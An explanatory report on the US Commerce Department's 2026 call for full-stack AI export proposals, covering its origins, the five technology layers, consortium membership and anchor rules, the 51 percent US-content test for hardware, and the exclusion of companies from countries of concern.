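# The Commerce Department's 2026 Call for Proposals under the American AI Exports Program

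## Where the call for proposals came from

On April 1, 2026, the US Department of Commerce invited American companies to form groups and propose complete packages of artificial intelligence technology, from chips to finished applications, for the US government to promote to foreign buyers. The invitation, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), was the first under the American AI Exports Program, which President Donald Trump had ordered the previous summer. Companies had until June 30 to apply. Commerce received 78 applications and named the first 33 packages on November 16.

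A "stack" is the set of technical layers an AI service depends on, and a full-stack package covers all of them: hardware, data, models, security and applications. The company or companies offering a package are called a consortium. When Commerce selects, or "designates," a package, it adds it to a menu that American officials can show to foreign governments and businesses. The companies still have to make the sale themselves, but officials can offer introductions, publicity, some help with other parts of the US government, and a government recommendation.

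The US government promotes American AI abroad partly for ordinary trade reasons and partly for strategic ones. In the Department of Commerce's (2026) announcement of April 1, William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary for International Trade, spoke of expanding exports and supporting "high-value U.S. jobs". He also wanted the world's next generation of AI infrastructure to be built on American technology, standards and values. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of national security and closer ties with allies.

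None of them spelled out how sales would produce influence, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. An AI service in a foreign hospital or tax office depends on a data center, a cloud provider and a model, and replacing any of these once the service is in daily use takes time and money. A country that builds on American or Chinese suppliers will therefore probably keep them for some years. In the call, Commerce accordingly favored markets where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", a legal category in which China matters most. The sponsors gave their reasons without estimating the exports or jobs to expect.

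### Promotion and control in one department

Governments help companies sell abroad through export promotion. Trade officers in other countries find customers for them, and diplomats support their bids. Governments can also block sales through export controls, which require a company to get a license before it ships certain sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips, to a given destination. A server maker that wants to equip a data center in another country may therefore deal with some officials who want the sale to happen and others who must decide whether to allow it.

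The US Department of Commerce both promotes and controls exports. Its International Trade Administration, which issued the call, handles promotion and has offices in more than 100 American locations and 80 foreign markets. The agency's older programs include a network of trade officers called the US and Foreign Commercial Service, and the Advocacy Center, which organizes official backing for American companies competing for foreign contracts. Commerce presents the new program as an addition to these. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of most commercial technology. It administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses.

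The program brings export promotion and export control closer together without merging them. Applicants had to identify any items, destinations, uses, users or technical features that might fall under export controls and describe how they would comply. Because a consortium could apply without having a buyer, Commerce accepted preliminary information and did not require the end user's name if it was still unknown. Selection does not guarantee a license, and every later sale must still comply with export controls. American trade officers could therefore recommend a package to a foreign ministry before other Commerce officials have cleared its chips for that country.

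### The order of July 2025

The idea first appeared as policy in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, a think tank explainer, quotes the plan as calling for a program within Commerce that would gather full-stack export proposals from industry. Several other agencies would help arrange deals that met security requirements and standards approved by the United States. Trump signed three executive orders on AI alongside the plan, according to the AI Law Wiki's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Executive Order 14320, dated July 23, 2025, was the one on exports.

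An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and this one is short. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump set out a policy of extending American leadership in AI and reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". He gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program and told it to issue a public call. Every proposal would have to do five things:

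1. Include a full-stack package, with a description of whether and to what extent its hardware is made in the United States.
2. Identify the countries or regional blocs it is aimed at.
3. Explain, at a high level, who will build, own and operate the data centers and related infrastructure.
4. Detail the federal incentives and support the applicants want.
5. Comply with export controls, with the rules on American investment in foreign technology, and with policies on who may receive American technology.

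For hardware, Trump asked for a description of American content but set no minimum. Commerce later introduced the 51 percent figure that applicants had to address. The department kept all five of Trump's requirements in the call and added others, including information about who owns and controls the members, a statement of how the package serves the national interest, and disclosure of hardware supplied by companies tied to countries of concern.

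The Secretary of Commerce chooses the packages, but must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. (The call refers to the Secretary of Defense as the Secretary of War, the administration's newer title.) As the order is worded, none of these four officials can veto a choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security is not among them, as it is already part of Commerce.

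Trump assigned a separate interagency body, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, to coordinate federal financing. The Secretary of State chairs it in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator. Congress provided for the group in a 2019 law on commercial diplomacy, and President Joe Biden established it by memorandum in June 2024. Its members control or influence the loans, guarantees, insurance and studies that the government can offer exporters, and Trump told them to use those tools for the selected packages as far as the law allows. He also allowed senior officials from the Small Business Administration and the science office to join.

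The Secretary of State is also responsible, in consultation with the group, for writing a single government strategy to promote American AI and its standards abroad, analyzing foreign rules that hinder American products, and helping partner countries create conditions in which those products can operate. Commerce therefore decides which packages the government will back, while State handles much of the diplomacy and the coordination of finance. The order provided no new funds, so agencies have to carry it out with their existing tools and appropriations.

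### From the order to the call

Commerce launched the program on October 21, 2025, the last day of the 90-day period Trump had allowed, but companies had nothing to apply to yet. About a week later, the department published a request for information in the Federal Register. American agencies usually gather outside opinion this way before they set a program's rules. The request contained 28 questions, and the department wanted answers from exporters, possible foreign buyers, trade associations and civil society.

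The questions show that much was still undecided three months after the order. Commerce asked whether the list of layers needed clarifying and what difficulties a consortium would have in covering them all. It asked whether a consortium should have a minimum number of members or a required lead company, and when a foreign company, such as "a country's national champion", should be able to join. It also asked which countries to put first, which forms of federal support would be most useful, whether to favor some ways of owning and running data centers, and whether to choose many consortia or few.

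Commerce first asked for answers by November 28, 2025, and later extended the deadline. The docket shows 238 comments. By April the department had settled many of the questions it had raised. It required a lead company, set no minimum or maximum number of members, put no cap on the number of packages it might select, and made a narrow exception for national champions. The call did not include the idea of a "trusted partner" status, which would have certified foreign countries or companies in advance. It is hard to tell how much the comments influenced these decisions, because Commerce did not discuss them in the notice or explain why it preferred one answer to another.

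On March 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that a 90-day window would open on April 1. It also described two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers all the layers to foreign markets without needing a particular customer. These teams would be the government's regular offer to allies and partners. An on-demand consortium forms for one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires.

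Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the rollout as "delayed and sometimes marred by confusion". Axios gave no examples, so the remark alone is weak evidence, but the dates give some support to the claim of delay. More than eight months passed between Trump's order and the opening of the call, including more than five after the program's launch in October, so companies that wanted to take part had to wait until spring. Commerce missed no deadline, because Trump had set one for establishing the program and another for companies to submit proposals once a call was out, but none for the call itself.

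Two weeks after the Axios report, there was new cause for confusion. Commerce had said in March that the call would include both pre-set and on-demand consortia, but the call that opened on April 1 was for pre-set consortia only. The department left on-demand consortia to future notices or guidance. A company that had one foreign deal in prospect and didn't want to assemble all the layers had seemed able to apply in March, but now had to wait for instructions.

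The rest of the timetable followed the order closely. Trump had required proposals within 90 days of the call, which opened on April 1, and the window closed on the ninetieth day, June 30, at 5 p.m. Eastern time. The notice did not appear in the printed Federal Register until April 10, but Commerce had linked to it from its announcement on the opening day. Companies filed through a website, and the National AI Center, a new office at Commerce, received the proposals and coordinated their handling. The department said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis, so early applicants might hear back before the deadline.

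### From "AI" to "SI"

Commerce now calls the program the American SI Exports Program. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. By October 2, the office that had received the proposals had also been renamed, as the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) shows.

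The order's new term, "superintelligence" (SI), covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Crop-disease classifiers and hospital scheduling tools qualify, as do the most advanced models, and the range of products a consortium may export is the same as before. The term could be misunderstood because AI developers usually use it to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

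The legal definition may still change. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose statutory language for "super intelligence". Usage remains mixed. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department applied the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records. In early December, Giella found some federal agencies still writing "AI". Agencies do not have to rewrite documents they issued before the order, so the April 2026 call, with the rules that govern the 78 applications, still uses "AI" throughout.

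## What counts as a full-stack package and who must stand behind it

Applicants under the April call had to offer something in each of five layers of technology, and the main supplier of each layer had to join the consortium. In the notice, the International Trade Administration also set three tests for the company that leads the consortium.

### The five layers

A hospital network that wants software to help its doctors read X-rays would need something from every layer:

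1. AI-optimized hardware and related infrastructure, which includes chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. The hospitals might buy servers for their own buildings or rent computing power from a cloud company.
2. Data pipelines and labeling systems. One example is software that removes patients' names from old X-rays and passes the images to radiologists, who mark the fractures.
3. AI models and systems. Here this would be a model that has learned from the marked images to recognize a fracture.
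4. Security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems, such as a tool that checks who is using the model and blocks attempts to extract patients' data.
5. AI applications for a particular sector or task. The doctor's application would show the X-ray with the suspected fracture highlighted.

An application can also be a physical product. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a web page for applicants, describes the fifth layer as the final "software or hardware product" that applies AI to a real-world function. An X-ray machine with a built-in fracture detector would presumably qualify.

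Commerce promised to interpret the layers "expansively" so that proposals could represent products customers can use. A consortium must serve the function of each layer, but it need not supply every item listed. For instance, it could fill the hardware layer with cloud services alone. A group that sells a finished model may have little labeling left to do, and it could probably fill the data layer with software that cleans incoming scans. Commerce gave no example of a product too minor to count, so applicants had to judge the lower limit themselves.

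### Who must join

In each layer, the company that provides the largest share of the products and services by value must belong to the consortium. Applicants count services at their contract value and goods at their ex-factory price, which excludes shipping and distributors' margins. One company can be the main provider in several layers. Commerce requires no particular legal structure, so a consortium can be a joint venture or just a set of contracts.

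Other suppliers can stay outside as subcontractors, and so can local implementation partners, the companies in the buyer's country that install the system, train the staff or maintain the equipment.

Imagine that an American group offers the X-ray system to a hospital network abroad for $100 million. The companies and figures here are hypothetical.

| Layer | Providers and value | Who must join |
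|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure ($60 million) | Cloud company, $28 million; server maker, $22 million; network supplier, $10 million | Cloud company |
| Data ($6 million) | Labeling firm, $4 million; cloud company, $2 million | Labeling firm |
| Models ($12 million) | Model developer, $12 million | Model developer |
| Security ($5 million) | Cloud company, $3 million; security specialist, $2 million | Cloud company |
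| Applications ($17 million) | Imaging company, $9 million; records company, $5 million; local installer, $3 million | Imaging company |

Four companies have to join, and together they supply $58 million of the package. The rule compares suppliers only within a layer, so the server maker can stay out even though its servers are worth more than five times what the labeling firm provides.

A modest change in the hospitals' order could change the membership. If the hospitals decided to keep patients' images on their own premises and moved $5 million from cloud services to servers, the server maker would provide $27 million of the hardware layer and the cloud company $23 million. The server maker would then have to join, and the cloud company would have to stay in as the main provider of security.

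A pre-set consortium applies before it has a buyer, so it has to work from a typical order. Commerce did not explain how to construct that order. It also did not address what happens when a real customer buys a different mix, including whether the consortium must add a member.

Much of an AI server's value can come from processors that the server maker buys from another company, and Commerce did not specify which company counts that value. The natural reading is that the server maker counts the full price of the finished server, just as a cloud company counts the full value of its contract, including hardware. If so, a chip designer has to join only when it sells directly into the package and is the largest supplier in the layer.

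Suppliers that don't join as members may still have to appear in the proposal. The membership rules require applicants to identify subcontractors and local partners only where this is necessary to calculate the hardware's US content, which has its own 51 percent test. But in the list of required contents, Commerce also asked for a description that covers the two largest providers after the members in the hardware, data and application layers. In the hospital package these are the server maker, the network supplier, the records company and the local installer. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and a cautious applicant would have named all four, since only the security specialist could clearly be omitted.

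### Who can lead

Each consortium needs one anchor member, which assembles the group, files the proposal and acts as the government's single point of contact. An anchor has to pass three tests:

1. It must affirm that it has experience of providing products or services internationally, and that it can manage delivery in several countries.
2. It must be organized under US federal or state law and have its principal place of business in the United States. If it has an ultimate parent company, the parent must meet the same two conditions.
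3. It cannot be a company that was incorporated in a country of concern or that has its main place of business there. No such country, and no company or national of one, may own or control it through a majority of its votes or equity.

The condition on parent companies prevents many businesses with operations in the United States from leading a consortium. A long-established Ohio subsidiary with American managers and factories cannot lead one if its parent is in Tokyo or London, though it can still be an ordinary member within Commerce's limits on foreign participation.

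A company based in China already fails the second test, but the third can also exclude a company whose owner is a person and which has no parent company. For example, a Texas firm owned by a Chinese citizen could pass the second test, read literally, and fail the third.

Suppose the cloud company in the hospital package is independent, has its headquarters in Virginia and already sells in a dozen countries. It can then lead the consortium. The labeling firm operates from Boston but has a British parent, which rules it out as anchor. The imaging company is incorporated in Delaware but fails because its principal place of business is Toronto. The model developer is American and independent but has never sold anything abroad, so it could not honestly affirm the international experience that Commerce wants. If the cloud company declined to lead, the group could invite the server maker to join,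 because a consortium may have more members than the rule requires.

The experience test is the loosest of the three. Commerce set no minimum number of years, countries or sales, and it relies initially on the anchor's own affirmation. An anchor must have the capacity to manage "multi-country delivery for that layer", although the test mentions no layer before this. Commerce may have expected the anchor to supply at least one layer itself, but it did not make that a condition. Even a group that aims at a single country needs an anchor that can affirm that it has the capacity to deliver in several.

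### What a proposal had to contain

Every proposal had to contain eight items: the five Trump had ordered, plus an overview of the consortium, a national interest statement and a disclosure of hardware from companies tied to countries of concern.

Commerce also wanted more detail than Trump had asked for. The overview had to give each member's role and layers. The package description had to cover the hardware's value, the privacy and security measures, and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards those measures would meet. Applicants could also mention federal support such as loans, guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance, feasibility studies and help with export controls.

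A proposal had to identify at least one target country or regional bloc, describe the relevant foreign competition there, and explain why the offer would advance American interests in that market. The hospital group would have had to find out whose imaging systems were already on sale in its target country. Its case would generally have been stronger if a Chinese supplier was a serious contender and American officials could plausibly sway the buyer.

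Applicants did not need to have a buyer yet. They could also include letters of intent from possible buyers, descriptions of local partners, plans for training workers, and notes on electricity, fiber connections or other infrastructure the package would need, but none of these was required.

The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* do not require the anchor to submit written verification that members have agreed to take part. Commerce expects agreements to be in place and encourages anchors to describe them or provide other evidence.

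### Pre-set and on-demand consortia

These rules come from the call for pre-set consortia, the standing teams whose packages American officials can present to any suitable buyer. An on-demand consortium, which forms for a single foreign deal, can be much smaller. If a health ministry already owns a data center and wants fracture-detection software to run in it, the team would need no hardware supplier and might consist of a model developer, an imaging company and a security firm.

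The on-demand route came much later. In September 2026 the Department of Commerce's website still listed it as "coming soon". When Commerce named the first 33 packages in November, it also announced that the on-demand route would open on November 30, according to *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. IANS reported that applicants would need to supply only the layers in the proposed transaction. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) gave the same date and also described a route for single deals without the full stack.

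Neither report mentioned a closing date or how far negotiations with the buyer must have gone before a team can apply. The April notice covers only pre-set teams, so the anchor tests and the membership rule may not apply in the same form to a company that already has a foreign deal.

### One company, or one layer

The eligibility rules appear to allow a single company to be a consortium, since they set no minimum number of members and let one member cover more than one layer. A company that is the largest provider in all five layers would satisfy the membership rule by itself. It would also be the anchor, so it would have to pass the three tests for that role. However, the word "consortium" ordinarily implies several members, and Commerce's introduction to the call describes pre-set consortia as "standing teams of AI companies".

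Such a company would not have to make everything in the package. It could buy chips, license a second model and hire local installers, as long as no other supplier provided more than it did in any layer. Large cloud companies are best placed to do this, especially if they can count the full value of a cloud contract as their own. The software company Salesforce's package, one of those Commerce selected, is an example of how much one supplier can cover. Stan describes it as running on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and AI agent platform, with a mix of models from Salesforce and other companies. Informatica handles the data governance.

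The opposite case is a buyer that wants only one layer. A foreign tax office may be content with its servers, model and applications but want American security software to protect them. The full-stack requirement allows this sale because it applies to what a consortium can offer. The International Trade Administration stated in the notice that a pre-set consortium must cover all five layers "even if any individual transaction later uses only a subset". The tax office could therefore buy only the security layer from a package on the menu.

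A security company pursuing only this customer seems to fit the on-demand route, though Commerce calls an on-demand consortium a "team" and the reports on the November round did not cover single-member applicants. The company could also stay out of the program and use Commerce's ordinary export services, which continue alongside it. Commerce can still support companies outside the program when it judges that to be in the national interest.

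### The difficulty for smaller specialists

A small company with one product could not have applied alone in April. A ten-person firm that makes a fracture detector, for example, would have needed partners for the hardware, the data and the security, and perhaps for the model, before any customer had shown interest. It would have had to negotiate with them and collect details of their ownership, and the government does not reimburse the cost of preparing a proposal. A large cloud company may be able to supply three or four layers with its own products. It can then hire the small firm as a subcontractor or use its own product instead.

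Commerce could have reconsidered the requirement after its request for information in the Federal Register (2025), but it kept all five layers for pre-set teams. Trump's order already called for full-stack packages, which limited how much the department could change the basic idea.

Several features of the call soften the effect. The broad reading of the layers makes it easier for a consortium to find a product that fills a gap, although it still has to find one. Buyers can take part of a package, so a specialist can make a sale even when the customer doesn't need its partners' products. A company can also belong to several consortia and play a different role in each. The fracture-detection firm could appear in packages from three competing cloud companies and benefit no matter which one the hospitals preferred.

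The membership rule gives some specialists limited protection. In the hospital package, the labeling firm contributes only 4 percent of the total value, but the larger companies cannot make it a subcontractor because it is the main provider in its layer. The firm would lose its right to membership if the cloud company expanded its own data tools until they were worth more than the firm's work.

None of this helps a specialist that cannot find partners. The on-demand route addresses the objection more directly, since companies do not have to cover layers the customer does not want. But it opened to applications eight months after the first call, and it suits companies that already have a foreign deal in prospect, which small firms without sales staff abroad are probably the least likely to have. IANS counted 19 anchors for the 33 selected packages, with several companies leading more than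 one. This suggests that leadership is somewhat concentrated, but it is weak evidence about small companies, which may well be taking part as ordinary members.

Specialists could also form a consortium that covers the five layers together, and some members might be competitors. Under the terms of the call, forming a consortium, joining one or winning designation gives members no immunity from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Two imaging companies could contribute different products to the hospital package, but they could not use the government's backing as a defense if they also agreed on what to charge other hospitals or promised to stay out of each other's markets. Companies can join several consortia, which adds to the risk because a company might learn one group's prices while helping to prepare a rival group's bid.

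## The 51 percent US-content test for hardware

The call sets a separate test for the hardware layer. Commerce presumes that a proposal meets "the U.S. content component of the national interest determination" if the applicants show through reasonable efforts that US content makes up at least 51 percent of the layer's aggregate value. US content is the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States. It is only one part of the national interest determination, which is the Commerce Secretary's overall judgment on whether to select a package.

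Commerce set no content test for the other four layers. Its separate 51 percent rule for AI models concerns who owns and controls the model.

### Counting American content

Applicants calculate the American share of the hardware layer's total value. The International Trade Administration counts US inputs, US assembly and US services associated with the manufacturing as US content. Because the measure depends on where manufacturing takes place, a Korean company's factory in Texas should add to US content, while an American company's factory in Malaysia should not.

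In a hypothetical example, a consortium offers the equipment for a data center at $100 million. More than half of that price is for accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the calculation in AI.

| Item | Price | US content | American value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $60 million | 35% | $21 million |
| Servers, without accelerators | $20 million | 60% | $12 million |
| Networking | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
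| Power and cooling | $10 million | 90% | $9 million |
| Total | $100 million | 47% | $47 million |

The package is four points short. If the server maker raised its US content from 60 to 80 percent, the servers would contribute $16 million and the total would be exactly 51 percent. Raising the accelerators' US content from 35 to about 42 percent would have the same effect. The consortium could instead reach 51 percent by adding a little over $10 million of generators and chillers with 90 percent US content.

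That last method works only if power and cooling equipment counts as part of the hardware layer. The layer covers "AI-optimized hardware and related infrastructure", and generators could well be related infrastructure, given Commerce's broad reading of the layers. But elsewhere in the call, Commerce listed energy among the "enabling-infrastructure considerations" that applicants could choose to mention. Without power and cooling, the original package has $38 million of American value out of $90 million, or 42 percent. The servers would then have to be almost entirely American for the package to reach 51 percent.

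Industry groups had asked Commerce to settle this. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the response to the request for information from the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, recommended including backup generators, switchgear and cooling systems. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's association, wanted energy and environmental control systems included. Commerce added the words "and related infrastructure" to Trump's description of the layer but didn't name the equipment.

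### Where the measure came from

Neither Trump's order nor Commerce's request for information, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program* (2025), proposed a percentage. The 51 percent figure almost certainly came from the department's older export services. A footnote in the call defines US content by referring applicants to the International Trade Administration's *Eligibility for Commercial Service Assistance*, the rules on who can get help from the US and Foreign Commercial Service.

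For many of these services, exporters must certify that their goods or services are of US origin or contain at least 51 percent US content. Under the terms in the U.S. Commercial Service's *Standards Compliant Check Quality Assurance and Control*, a company that intentionally makes a false certification can lose the service and any future ones.

The presumption closely resembles one the Advocacy Center uses. Under the International Trade Administration's *Policy Requirements for U.S. Advocacy*, officials presume that backing a bid is in the national interest if American goods and services make up at least 50 percent of its value. They can still back a bid below that level or decline to back one above it.

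The Advocacy Center, however, applies its percentage to the whole bid, while the call applies its own only to hardware, which probably makes the call's test harder for most AI packages to pass. If the hypothetical consortium also sold $60 million of software and services with 90 percent US content, its whole offer would have 63 percent US content and would easily pass the Advocacy Center's test. Its hardware would still have only 47 percent, below the 51 percent the call requires.

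Commerce gave no worked calculation in the call or in its FAQs. An older version of the U.S. Commercial Service guidelines, archived in 2009, does contain a formula for manufactured goods:

US content = ex-factory price − value contributed by foreign sources

The US-content percentage is the price minus payments to foreign sources, including suppliers and employees abroad, divided by the price. The formula therefore counts everything the exporter doesn't pay to foreign sources as US content, including its profit.

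### Chips designed in America and made in Taiwan

American companies design many of the leading accelerators, have them made in Taiwan, and buy much of the high-speed memory from Korean manufacturers. The US-content share of such a chip depends heavily on how Commerce treats design and profit.

Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000. Its American designer pays $4,000 to the factory in Taiwan and $5,000 for Korean memory, and spends $1,000 on testing and $9,500 on design work in the United States. The remaining $10,500 covers the designer's American overhead and profit. The table shows three ways to count US content and how each would affect the $100 million package.

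| What counts as American | Accelerator | Whole package |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 3% | 28% |
| Testing and design | 35% | 47% |
| Everything except payments abroad | 70% | 68% |

Commerce's definition in the call begins with value from "U.S.-based manufacturing", which suggests the first row. It also includes services associated with the manufacturing, and a company could argue that chip design is one of them. The 2009 formula leads to the last row. The choice of reading changes the package's US content by 40 points, ten times as much as the improvement in the servers did.

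Under its terms for certified trade missions, the Commercial Service admits foreign-made goods if they carry an American firm's name and have at least 51 percent US content. That description could fit either the accelerator or a machine that workers in Mexico assemble from American parts, so it doesn't settle how to treat design.

A higher profit can also raise the measured US content. If the designer raised its price to $40,000 and changed nothing else, the 2009 formula would put US content at 78 percent instead of 70. The Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, avoided this for some of its support with a 2012 rule that required more than 50 percent US content based on labor, material and direct overhead, "exclusive of any profit". The bank also applied the test to each product on an invoice, whereas the call allows an item with high US content to offset one with low US content.

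The Korean memory is a foreign input on all three counts, even though an American company buys it and sells it as part of its own product. If the designer could replace it with American-made memory at the same price, the US content of the accelerator in the middle row would rise from 35 to 52 percent, and that of the package from 47 to 57 percent.

### Cloud services

Commerce put cloud services in the hardware layer but defined US content in terms of manufacturing. That definition fits cloud services badly, because customers rent computing power and receive no hardware. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had pointed out that the government had not clarified whether exports meant hardware sales, American-run cloud services or both. IFP wanted cloud services to count, and ideally to have priority in countries that are not close allies, because they are usually faster to deploy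 and more secure.

Suppose a cloud company buys the $100 million of equipment from the earlier example, installs it in the customer's country and rents it out for its whole working life. The contract is worth $180 million, and the company spends $25 million on local electricity, staff and rent. Under the 2009 guidelines, US content for a service is its contract value minus foreign contributions. Subtracting the $25 million and the equipment's $53 million of foreign value leaves $102 million, or 57 percent of the contract. But if only American manufacturing counts, US content is $47 million, or 26 percent.

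Commerce could also ignore the contract and measure the US content of the equipment itself, which would again give 47 percent. This would be the most consistent approach, since the machines come from the same places whether the customer buys or rents them. If Commerce uses the older formula instead, a consortium that fails the test when it sells servers could pass by renting them out.

### How much of the hardware is American

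There seems to be no published estimate of how much of a complete AI server's value comes from US manufacturing. Evidence on individual components is patchy. PCBAA (2023), an association of American circuit board makers, put the US share of world circuit board supply at 4 percent, down from almost 30 percent two decades earlier. The Global Electronics Association's *U.S. AI Action Plan Should Revive Focus on the Electronics Inside* refers to numerous government and industry assessments that the country lacks adequate capacity to make the most advanced boards.

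Both associations want more government support for domestic electronics, and the 4 percent figure is more than three years old. It also covers all circuit boards, not just those in AI servers. But it suggests that a server maker could move final assembly to Texas and still import many of the parts. Raising US content from 60 to 80 percent, as in the example, might require new suppliers as well as a new assembly line.

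Industry groups had no percentage to respond to when they commented in late 2025, but some addressed domestic content requirements in general. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was the most direct, arguing in its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) that such requirements should play a limited part in deciding eligibility, "if incorporated at all". CCIA, a technology trade group, proposed in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) that consortia be judged by their "demonstrable capabilities". The National Foreign Trade Council argued that the United States "cannot provide every component" and that American companies should be as free to buy parts globally for data centers abroad as for those at home.

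These groups represent companies with international supply chains, so their preference is unsurprising, but the circuit board figures partly support their argument. The council also suggested a list of approved vendors whose goods and services would count as US content when a project applied for federal financing. The list would have spared applicants much of the work of tracing parts, but it could also have let an approved company's foreign-made components count as American. Commerce did not include it in the call.

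### Below 51 percent

Two passages in the call conflict on what happens to a package that misses the threshold. Under Section IV, the hardware provisions are "required" unless Commerce makes a case-by-case exception of the kind it allows for national champions, foreign companies that act as main suppliers in their home countries. Under Section IX, a proposal that does not satisfy the presumption "is not automatically disqualified". An all-American consortium with 47 percent US hardware content has no national champion, so it appears to be ineligible under Section IV but could still be considered under Section IX.

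Law firms have described the test differently. Pillsbury (2026) told clients that a proposal "must demonstrate" 51 percent, with a possible exception for national champions. Simpson Thacher (2026) said a consortium should show 51 percent to benefit from the presumption. CyberScoop's news report *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* (2026) includes both versions, first describing 51 percent as the level hardware needs to reach and later quoting the sentence about disqualification.

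The lenient reading is more convincing. In the hardware provisions, Commerce never said that applicants must reach 51 percent. The only thing it said they must do is disclose hardware from companies tied to countries of concern. Applicants can arguably comply by making that disclosure and reporting their US content, whatever it is. Commerce also wrote that if it learned a package was below 51 percent, it "may contact the proposer to request adjustments", which would be an odd way to treat an ineligible proposal. On the strict reading, the sentence in Section IX would help only packages with national champions, and Commerce gave no sign that it meant the sentence to be so narrow.

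The Department of Commerce FAQs offer a little more support. Their example of how a proposal might fail to comply with the program's requirements is a consortium that cannot affirm that it meets the ownership rules, and the example does not mention US content.

Commerce did not explain what could make up for a shortfall. The Advocacy Center's policy is probably the best guide, because its officials already make this kind of judgment. They consider the dollar value of the American exports, the chance of later sales, the benefit to American industry, the opportunities for smaller companies, and whether buying more from the United States is feasible. The invented consortium could point to its $47 million of American goods. If it had looked for American-made memory and found none, it could point to that too.

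A consortium that wins designation with 47 percent US content may face the 51 percent threshold again if it needs a loan. In priority sectors defined by Congress, the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) can offer the fullest financing that international rules allow for deals with at least 51 percent US content. Below that level, EXIM's *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria* require the deal to meet one of seven conditions. One is that the sale is worth at least $100 million. Another is that American sourcing is economically infeasible, which EXIM defines as raising prices by 20 percent, or by 30 percent if the American supplier is a small business. The applicant must also submit a written plan to expand its American workforce over the next three to five years.

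## How Chinese companies and technology are excluded

A package that passes the 51 percent test can still get almost half of its hardware, by value, from abroad. Commerce set further conditions for companies from China and a few other states, which it calls countries of concern. These conditions are strictest for AI models and loosest for hardware.

### Countries of concern

Commerce took its definition from section 8521 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense law, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. That section restricts American investment in sensitive foreign technology. Its list of countries, as Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589* reproduces it, is:

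- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros"

Taiwan is not on the list, so a Taiwanese chip factory counts as foreign for the US-content test but causes no problem here.

Maduro's capture on January 3, 2026, which White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* discusses, had already put the entry for Venezuela in doubt when the call opened. In October the Treasury, which administers the investment restrictions, proposed rules that leave Venezuela out because Maduro is no longer in power (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*). Those rules are not final. But Commerce cited the law itself, and a Venezuelan company could have argued in April that the entry had lapsed with the regime.

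The term covers more countries than China because the call uses the longer list in section 8521, so a Russian-owned software firm is also ineligible. Another part of the same law, on sanctions, defines the term as China alone, as Counsel Stack shows, and the law firm summary Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists only China, Hong Kong and Macau. In practice, most of the difficult questions are about China, the only one of these countries with a large AI industry.

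### The basic rule

A consortium may not include any member, subcontractor or local implementation partner that meets either of these conditions:

1. It is incorporated or has its principal place of business in a country of concern.
2. A country of concern, or a company or citizen of one, owns or controls it through a majority of its votes or equity.

Commerce can make exceptions to some of its ownership rules for foreign national champions, but not to this one.

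The first condition depends only on location. It covers the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, and also an American company's wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai. An American imaging company whose Shanghai engineers write part of an application may have to move that work, at least if Commerce regards the subsidiary as a subcontractor.

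For the second condition, Commerce used a different ownership test from the one in the investment law. The law's test adds Chinese holdings together and applies from 50 percent. The call's test applies only to a majority interest and refers to the interest of "an entity or national", in the singular. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a labeling firm, the firm fails the law's test but may well pass the call's. The same is true of a joint venture that an American and a Chinese company own equally.

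The call's ownership test is stricter than the investment law's in one respect. The law's test covers Chinese companies, state bodies and political leaders, and the call adds ordinary Chinese citizens. A software company that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese citizen would be ineligible, even if the owner is a permanent resident of the United States.

### Differences between the layers

The basic rule applies to the whole consortium. Commerce added these requirements for particular layers:

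| Layer | Additional requirement |
|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Applicants must disclose products and services from any company that meets either condition above |
| Data, security and applications | Members that supply these layers must pass the ownership and location tests, and the anchor must describe the package's privacy and security measures |
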